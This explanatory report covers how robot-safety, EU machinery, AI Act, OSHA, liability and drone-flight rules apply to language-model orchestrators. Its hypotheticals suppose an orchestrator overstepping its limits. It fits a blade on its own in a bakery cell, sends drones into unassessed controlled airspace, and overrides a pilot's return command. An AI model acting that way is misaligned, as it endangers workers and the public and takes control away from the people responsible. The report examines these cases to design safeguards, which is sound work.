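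More testing wouldn't solve the problem, because the hourly figures mainly describe hardware faults. For software, ISO 13849 relies on a written specification, structured design, reviews, tests and change control. Engineers can specify that an arm must stop when a person comes within 0.8 metres, then trace that requirement to particular lines of code. Nobody can trace it to particular weights among the billions in a language model. As of early December 2026, no language model appears to have received a performance level.

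The model can command motion within limits that a separate safety controller enforces, as long as those limits cover the hazard. For example, a speed cap offers little protection from a sharp tool.

### Turning written rules into fixed checks

A language model can also help to write a safety function without being part of it. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) describes such a system. During the design stage, a language model reads ISO 13849 and helps turn its requirements into a formula for the distance between a person and a robot arm. Engineers are meant to verify the formula. While the arm works, fixed software applies the formula without the language model.

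Two identical low-cost computer boards each run an image-recognition program that detects people. If a person enters the stop zone, the arm stops. The boards also monitor each other's signals and voltages, so one can keep protecting people while the other restarts, which takes about 40 seconds.

The team measured response times over 10,000 cycles in three scenes, one with a partly hidden worker. The system took 35 to 40 milliseconds on average, and 58 at worst, to go from camera to decision. But 10,000 cycles at that speed take only about six minutes, so the test may have missed longer delays.

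The paper's claims about compliance are inconsistent. Its title calls the design ISO-compliant, and the team says when discussing the fault tests that it consistently satisfies Category 3. In the conclusion, however, they describe only a path towards certification. The evidence supports only this last claim.

- A performance level needs failure rates for the hardware, and the paper gives none.
- It doesn't report how often the system fails to see a person. Two boards running the same program could both miss the same worker, and neither would register a fault.
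- The system takes about 2 seconds to detect a failed sensor. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, so everything depends on the other board still having a good view.

The formula is also a problem because it makes no separate allowance for how far the person walks while the arm brakes. It multiplies the highest closing speed by the 58-millisecond delay, then adds 1.5 times the arm's braking distance. For the slow arm in the earlier separation example, which moves at 0.5 metres per second and stops in 0.3 seconds, this gives a protected distance of 0.23 metres. The standard separation formula gives 0.68 metres with the same delay. Someone who walked into the 0.23-metre zone would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.4 metres per second.

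An engineer who compared the two formulas would catch this error, which is a strong reason for human verification. Redundant boards would not help, since both would apply the same wrong distance.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues also tested programs for spotting unusual objects and unusual behaviour, such as a sudden fall. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the programs averaged 0.68 for objects and 0.75 for behaviour, and scored 0.45 on one set of object tests. They ran on a separate workstation and are far from ready to protect anyone.

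### The gripper and the blade

Suppose a bakery's robot works beside two people, packing rolls with a soft silicone gripper. The integrator has assessed the cell for this job. A blade for the same arm is still on the tool rack from a trial. A manager asks the orchestrator to pack half-loaves, but none arrive on the conveyor, so the orchestrator swaps the gripper for the blade and starts to cut. Every command is valid, and the arm stays within its speed and force limits.

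| Part of the assessment | Why it lapses | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The cell was for packing, and it now cuts | The employer decides whether to allow cutting, and the integrator defines it |
| Hazards and severity | A contact that would have bruised can now sever a tendon | Integrator |
| Force and pressure limits | They assumed a soft, broad surface | Integrator |
| Protected zone | The blade may reach farther or weigh more than the gripper | Integrator |
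| Cleaning and clearing jams | Hands now go near an edge | Integrator and employer |
| Instructions and training | The workers learned to work beside a gripper | Employer |

The arm manufacturer's certificate is still valid if the blade is within the arm's permitted load and uses. The tests of the emergency stop circuit are also still valid. But stopping the arm gives less protection than before, because somebody can still cut a hand on a stationary blade.

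The required performance level may also rise. If people are often near the arm and can usually avoid it, the required level is b when the arm could only bruise them and d when it could injure them permanently. If the scanner already meets level d, only its zone needs changing.

The force limit itself is wrong, so no performance level can make it safe. If the blade's edge is a tenth of a millimetre wide and touches skin along 20 millimetres, the contact area is 2 square millimetres, and a force of 100 newtons produces 50 newtons per square millimetre. The cobot specification allows roughly 2 to 3 newtons per square millimetre on the hand and forearm in a sustained contact. To meet that figure, the force would have to be limited to about 5 newtons, which is less than most cobots can reliably detect. Even that would be little evidence of safety, since the researchers behind the limits measured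 pain from blunt contact, not cuts. The bakery needs a guard or enough distance to keep people away from the blade.

Whoever discovers the change should stop the cell and keep it stopped until the integrator has finished a new assessment. If the bakery connected the orchestrator itself, it may have no outside integrator, and its own engineers would then have to do the assessment.

The bakery could easily prevent this by locking the blade in a cupboard. If it needs both tools, each could carry a coded plug that the safety controller reads, without relying on the orchestrator's report of which tool it picked up. When the blade is attached, the controller would power the arm only if a guard door is closed. An integrator who assesses both arrangements in advance can let the orchestrator switch between them freely.

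### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. The old directive still governs machines sold in December 2026. Some notices give the date as 14 January, a miscalculation that the EU corrected within days of publication, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. In October, Cyprus's labour inspectorate still gave the earlier date in a notice that Politis printed.

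The regulation sets stricter procedures for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and for machines with such systems built in. The manufacturer can't certify these itself. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirms that an independent testing organisation, called a notified body, has to take part.

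This stricter procedure covers only systems that ensure a safety function. It could apply to a learning vision system that stops the arm when it detects a person, but would not apply to an orchestrator that only chooses which roll to pack. It's less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a model that learned during training but no longer changes. IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements* reports that manufacturers' associations complained about this uncertainty and asked for at least two more years, then dropped the request without giving a reason.

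Another requirement, which isn't limited to safety functions, covers control systems that have self-evolving behaviour or logic and work with some autonomy. They must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. An orchestrator that saves lessons for its next run, as Claude's team did for it at Genentech, arguably has logic that evolves even though the model stays the same. If so, the bakery's cell would break the rule when it began to cut, even if the arm never left its permitted area. The regulation also forbids operators and the machine itself from changing safety settings in ways that could create a hazard.

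Manufacturers must also make sure that connecting another device, including a remote one, doesn't create a hazardous situation. Industry groups want to delay the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, takes full effect. They estimate the cost at more than €1 million for each family of machines built on the same control design. The European Trade Union Confederation replies that companies that haven't prepared by now wouldn't use extra time to do so. As of early December, no postponement appears to have passed.

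### When a change makes someone a manufacturer

The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after the machine has gone on the market or into service, that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change counts only if dealing with that risk takes either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or extra measures for the machine's stability or strength.

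Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. According to *Machinery regulation gets an update* in Controls, Drives & Automation, these include a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a machine meets the law. The assessment can cover only the affected part if the rest of the machine is no more dangerous than before.

Adding the blade would probably count as a substantial modification because nobody planned it, it brings a new hazard, and the interlocked door would need a connection to the safety controller. If a simple fixed screen were enough, the change might not count as substantial, although workplace law would still require the employer to make the cell safe. A new program that moves the same rolls with the same gripper inside the assessed limits would not count, because otherwise the orchestrator's owner would become a manufacturer with every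 job.

The difficult cases lie between these. An orchestrator might receive a software update that lets it use more tools, or combine permitted actions into tasks the integrator did not foresee. The EU's official guide should help, but in April the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) recorded "slow progress" on substantial modification. IBF Solutions says the Commission expects to publish the guide in the last quarter of 2026. The Commission had released only draft chapters, dated 18 October, and had not announced a publication date.

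### The AI Act after the July changes

AI that protects people from a machine was due to fall under two sets of technical rules, the EU's Machinery Regulation and its AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, largely removed that overlap. Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation.

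| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, including its own rules on self-evolving systems |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, and the latest date for the new AI requirements for machinery |

The new AI requirements may therefore arrive more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation starts. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, stresses in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the existing health and safety requirements apply in full during that time. It also stresses that the strength of the new requirements will depend on what the Commission writes.

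Whether an orchestrator counts as high-risk depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The July regulation excludes AI that serves only non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or performance. But it includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, even if the provider intended it only for automation.

The design of the cell may therefore determine whether the orchestrator is a safety component. If a safety controller keeps people safe whatever the orchestrator commands, the orchestrator's failure wouldn't endanger them, and the provider has a good argument that it isn't one. In the bakery, a single bad decision put a blade next to two workers, so that argument would fail. The high-risk classification also applies only if the product needs an outside conformity assessment, so an orchestrator can be dangerous without being high-risk in law.

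### OSHA and lockout

The United States has no federal machine-safety law for AI like the one the EU is preparing, and OSHA appears to have no standard specifically for industrial robots. Instead, general duties require employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and to guard dangerous parts of machines, such as a blade within reach of people.

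R15.06 is voluntary, but OSHA can use it as evidence that an industry recognises a hazard and knows how to reduce it. An employer that didn't assess each application would find it harder to claim that it couldn't have known about the blade.

During servicing and maintenance, workers also need protection from machines that start unexpectedly. OSHA's lockout standard requires the employer to have written procedures and train staff. Before reaching into the danger area, a worker shuts the machine down, cuts off its energy with a device such as a circuit breaker or valve, and locks that device. The worker then releases stored energy, such as compressed air in a gripper, and checks that the machine is de-energized.

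An orchestrator can't isolate a machine's energy with a tool call. Under the standard, push buttons, selector switches and other control-circuit devices don't count as isolating energy, and a "pause" command is weaker than any of them. Suppose a loaf jams and the orchestrator pauses the arm. A worker reaches in and pulls the loaf out, the camera shows a clear path, and the orchestrator restarts the arm. If the worker had put their own lock on the breaker, the arm would have stayed still until they removed the lock.

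The lockout requirement has an exception for minor tool changes and adjustments during normal production, if they are routine, repetitive and integral to the work, and if other measures protect the worker effectively. Operators of many cells rely on it to clear small jams. An orchestrator could make the exception harder to use, because a task it has just invented is hardly routine. Employers can avoid disputes over which tasks qualify by fitting a safety-rated interlock that holds the arm still while anyone is inside, and by requiring full lockout for anything outside a short list of known tasks.

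### Who answers for an injury?

Suppose the blade cuts one of the bakery's workers. In the United States, the worker would normally claim workers' compensation, which pays without proof of fault but usually bars the worker from suing the employer. The worker could still sue the arm's manufacturer, the integrator or the model provider. State law governs those claims, and courts have not settled when software counts as a product.

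The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, will make EU law clearer by expressly treating software, including AI, as a product, whether it comes on a disk or runs in a data centre. The directive covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

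If the integrator sold the cell with the orchestrator installed and the blade within its reach, the integrator is the most obvious defendant, because it assembled a product that could equip itself with a blade beside two workers. The manufacturer of a defective component, which can be software, is also liable. The worker could claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

The arm's manufacturer has a better defence. The arm moved as commanded and stayed within its limits, so the worker would need to show a defect in the arm itself, such as a safety setting that any connected program could change.

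The bakery's position is different if it added the orchestrator or the blade later. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service is treated as a manufacturer. The bakery might therefore face a product claim on top of its duties as an employer, although national rules on workplace injuries may limit what its staff can claim from it.

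The model provider's position is the least certain. A general-purpose model that chooses the wrong tool is not necessarily defective, because defectiveness depends on the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. A provider could argue that it never meant its model to control a knife, but this would be less convincing if it published a standard for connecting its models to robot arms. Instructions that require independent hardware limits would strengthen the provider's case and weaken that of an integrator who ignored them.

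A court can order a company to disclose evidence it holds, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. A log of tool calls, model versions and safety settings could therefore protect a careful integrator as well as help the worker.

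Because of the directive's start date, one accident could also involve two liability regimes. If the bakery bought its arm in 2024 and the orchestrator came on the market in 2027, a claim about the arm would fall under the 1985 rules and a claim about the orchestrator under the new ones. Neither set covers damage to property that a business uses only for its work, so contracts, insurance and other national law would determine who pays for a broken arm or a ruined batch.

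## How do flight rules apply?

Unlike a cobot, which stays in the cell its integrator assessed, a drone can leave the area its operator checked in less than a minute. Flight rules therefore cover not only the aircraft but also where each flight goes, how high it flies, who is underneath and who can intervene. They give a person or company the same duties whether a pilot, a conventional program or an orchestrator plans the route.

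### The pilot's duties under Part 107

In the United States, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations covers most commercial flights by drones that weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms). *Part 107* (eCFR, 2016) makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight and gives the pilot final authority over it. The pilot must be a certified person aged at least 16, so a language model can't be the remote pilot in command.

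The pilot must also be able to direct the aircraft. FAA guidance in *AC 107-2A* (2021) allows an autopilot to fly a planned route if the pilot can change the route or height, or order an immediate landing. The pilot may do this through software, without a joystick. The National Academies point out that even a fully pre-programmed flight therefore needs a control link.

An orchestrator could interfere with the pilot's ability to control a drone. If the pilot orders a drone home and the orchestrator sends it back to work five seconds later, the pilot is arguably no longer in command. A command from the pilot should therefore lock the orchestrator out until the pilot hands control back.

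Several other duties limit what an orchestrator can arrange:

| Duty | Consequence for an orchestrator |
|---|---|
| The pilot must be able to see the drone with unaided eyes throughout the flight | A map or video feed doesn't count |
| One person may command only one drone at a time | Automation doesn't change the limit |
| Before flight, the pilot must assess the weather, airspace, people and ground hazards | A new destination can make the assessment out of date |
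| Flights in controlled airspace near airports need prior authorisation | A clear route isn't enough |
| The drone must give way to all other aircraft | Something has to detect them in time |

Part 107 also bans flight over people unless they are taking part in the operation, they are under a protective roof or in a parked vehicle, or the drone qualifies for one of four categories. The first category covers drones that weigh up to 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and have no exposed rotors that could cut skin. In the second and third, an impact must not injure a person more than a rigid object would by transferring 11 and 25 foot-pounds of energy (about 15 and 34 joules), respectively. The fourth requires an airworthiness certificate.

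A one-kilogram weight has 15 joules of kinetic energy after falling 1.5 metres. The drone that hit the boy in Orlando carried about 200 joules, although a drone that crumples transfers only part of its energy.

Part 107 doesn't mention language models, but its definition of a drone system includes the components that control the aircraft. Those components arguably include an orchestrator. If they do, the pilot must check before each flight that the orchestrator is also in a condition for safe operation, but the rule doesn't specify how to check a language model.

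### Waivers for shows and fleets

Without a waiver, a show with 500 drones would need 500 pilots. The FAA can waive the limit of one aircraft per pilot if it finds that the applicant can carry out the operation safely. The applicant has to describe the operation in full and show that it is safe. For a light show, this means explaining how one pilot will control the fleet, how the software keeps the drones apart, how the crew keeps the audience at a distance, and what a drone does if it loses its link, position signal or power.

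The waiver names a responsible person and sets conditions that the operator must follow. It leaves every other rule in force, so one pilot with permission to fly ten drones must still be able to see all ten. A night show whose drones lack the anti-collision lights that Part 107 requires also needs a waiver from that rule.

A fleet of inspection drones goes through the same process, but its routes change more often than those of a rehearsed show. If the application described fixed routes that a person reviews before take-off, the waiver probably wouldn't cover an orchestrator that redirects drones in flight. The operator should ask the FAA to amend the waiver before adding the orchestrator. Even a suitable waiver can't prevent a mistake in that day's settings, such as the wrong heading in Orlando.

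### The proposed Part 108

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a rule for routine drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. It is not yet law. An executive order set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final rule, according to the law firm DLA Piper's summary, *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA missed that deadline and sent its final version to the White House for review on 10 July. The contents were not yet public then, according to Harrison's *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (2026).

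AVweb reports that the review was still under way on 3 December and that Congress set a deadline of 7 December. No final rule appears to have been published by 5 December, and the final version may differ from the proposal described here.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rules would move the main responsibility from the individual pilot to the company operating the drones. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate. DroneXL's *New FAA drone rules Part 108 explained* (2025) quotes the FAA's reasoning that the pilot's role shrinks as drones become more autonomous.

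| | Part 107 | Proposed Part 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | Remote pilot | Operating company |
| Line of sight | Required without a waiver | Not required |
| Several drones per person | Requires a waiver | FAA decides case by case |
| Control | Manual or automated | Mostly high-level commands to automated systems |
| Location | Anywhere that meets the rules | Within an area the FAA has approved |

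Lower-risk operations would need a permit. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained*, a training company's summary, puts the limit for a survey and inspection permit at 25 drones. Larger or riskier operations would need a certificate, which would require the company to have a formal system for managing safety risks. The drone's manufacturer would state how many aircraft one coordinator can oversee.

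These arrangements would suit an orchestrator better than Part 107 does, because the company could get approval for a fleet and an area instead of asking for a waiver from each rule. DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry groups objected to the limited manual control, telling the FAA that the proposal would effectively rule out direct piloting. They also objected that the FAA would stop issuing new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond line of sight without giving current waiver holders a clear way to switch to the new rules.

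One person can't steer 25 drones by hand, and a hurried manual correction can cause a crash. But if the coordinator's commands pass through the same software as the orchestrator's, one fault could disable both. A separate way to order the drones to return or land would keep most of the benefit of manual control without anyone having to steer them.

### Who gives way?

Under the proposal, companies called automated data service providers would help keep drones apart by comparing their planned routes. An orchestrator that changed a route would therefore have to submit the new one and wait for the result. Drones would also have to detect and avoid aircraft that broadcast their position.

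The dispute is about crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position. Drones currently have to give way to all of them. According to the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), Part 108 drones would instead have priority over crewed aircraft, except that they would still give way to any aircraft that broadcasts its position, is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, is in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or is over one of the most densely populated areas.

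More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed this change. Many objected that crewed aircraft would find it hard in practice to give way to drones. If a helicopter and a drone approach each other at a combined 60 metres per second and the helicopter's pilot first sees the drone at 300 metres, the pilot has 5 seconds to react. Others replied that requiring low-flying aircraft to broadcast their position was the only workable solution, because equipment that detects aircraft that aren't broadcasting is expensive and unproven. The FAA reopened the question for two weeks in January 2026 and asked about cheaper, portable transmitters.

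Whichever side wins, a language model is too slow to handle collision avoidance. Conventional software on the drone has to do that, and the orchestrator must not be able to cancel an avoidance manoeuvre.

### Europe's risk-based method

The European Union lets operators fly small drones within sight and away from crowds without prior approval. Riskier flights usually need an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The usual method for this assessment is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which an international group of aviation authorities developed.

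The operator first finds the ground risk class from the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. The air risk class, from a (lowest) to d, reflects the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. A table combines the two into an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how much the operator has to prove. For a drone up to 1 metre across with a top speed of 25 metres per second, version 2.5 of the method gives these results before any measures to reduce the risk:

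| Site, outside controlled airspace | Ground risk class | Air risk class | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland with 5 to 50 people per square kilometre | 3 | b | II |
| Town with 500 to 5,000 people per square kilometre | 5 | c | IV |

A parachute could lower the ground risk class in the town, but the assurance level would stay at IV because of the air risk. To lower the level, the operator would also have to reduce the chance of meeting another aircraft, for example by flying only where and when there is little traffic.

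A higher level requires stronger evidence about the aircraft, the crew, the procedures and the maintenance. Some requirements need only the operator's own declaration, but others need test results or an independent check. The operator must also show that the drone will stay inside its planned area. At the stricter levels of this containment requirement, software whose errors could send the drone beyond the safety buffer must meet a recognised development standard. A language model would have great difficulty meeting such a standard, so the operator would need a separate geofence that the orchestrator can't change.

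SORA's requirements depend on where the drone flies, whereas Part 107 sets fixed limits that the FAA can waive individually. Part 108's proposed population categories would bring the US closer to the European approach. Both depend on a good estimate of how many people are below, and average population density can be misleading. A field in an area with 20 people per square kilometre may hold 5,000 on the day of a festival.

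### Four drones and a new site

Suppose four drones are photographing pylons over farmland in the US. Each is 60 centimetres across and doesn't qualify for flight over people. One pilot can see all four and has a waiver to command them together. An alert comes in about storm damage at a substation 3 kilometres away, in a town and inside an airport's controlled airspace. The orchestrator reassigns the drones to the substation mid-flight. They have enough battery, and the model's instructions include "follow all aviation rules and avoid people".

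The drones need authorisation before they enter controlled airspace. Flying there without it is illegal, even if no other aircraft are nearby. Around many US airports, an automated service can grant authorisation almost immediately for flights up to a set height, but somebody has to request it.

**People and obstacles below.** The pilot assessed the farmland, not the town or the road on the way to it. The map may not show a street market or a new crane, and the drones' cameras would show the market only when the drones were almost overhead. Two Amazon delivery drones hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, Amazon ruled out a fault in the drones and resumed flights two days later with closer visual inspections of the landscape.

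A pilot 3 kilometres from a 60-centimetre drone couldn't tell which way it was facing and probably couldn't see it at all. At that distance the drone spans about 0.7 arcminutes, while normal eyesight resolves about 1. An observer at the substation wouldn't solve this, because Part 107 requires the pilot to be able to see the drone too. A second pilot could take over only if both pilots could keep the drone in sight during the handover, and the second pilot would also need permission to command all four drones.

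The waiver lets one pilot command four drones under the conditions in the certificate. If those conditions limit the work to farmland or to reviewed routes, the new job violates them. The pilot remains responsible even if the orchestrator never consulted the pilot, and so has good reason to require that it does.

The general instruction could help the model choose a better route, but it wouldn't satisfy any of these checks:

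| Check | What has to exist before the drones leave |
|---|---|
| Airspace | An authorisation for that place, time and height |
| People and obstacles | A current assessment of the route and site |
| Supervision | A pilot who can see and redirect the drones, or a waiver from the line-of-sight rule |
| Approved operation | A waiver whose conditions cover the new job |

Under the proposed Part 108, the move could be legal without a pilot, provided the substation is inside the company's approved area, the population below is within the limits of its permit or certificate, and the new routes pass the separation check. In the EU, moving the same drones from farmland to a town would raise the assurance level from II to at least IV. Some European authorisations cover any site that meets stated conditions, but an authorisation limited to level II wouldn't cover this site.

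The operator can have a validator treat every reassignment as a request. It would compare the destination with a list of approved sites that gives each site's boundary, maximum height, permitted hours and authorisation expiry date. The pilot still has to confirm that the drones will stay in sight and that the ground is clear. If anything is missing, the drones should finish their work on the pylons or return home rather than hover.

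### Military drones

Military drones fall under separate rules. Part 107 doesn't apply to public aircraft operations, which include military flights, and the EU's civil drone rules also exclude military flights. Armed forces approve their own aircraft and crews, though they generally coordinate with civil authorities when they share airspace. The law on weapons and the use of force also imposes duties that civil flight rules don't.
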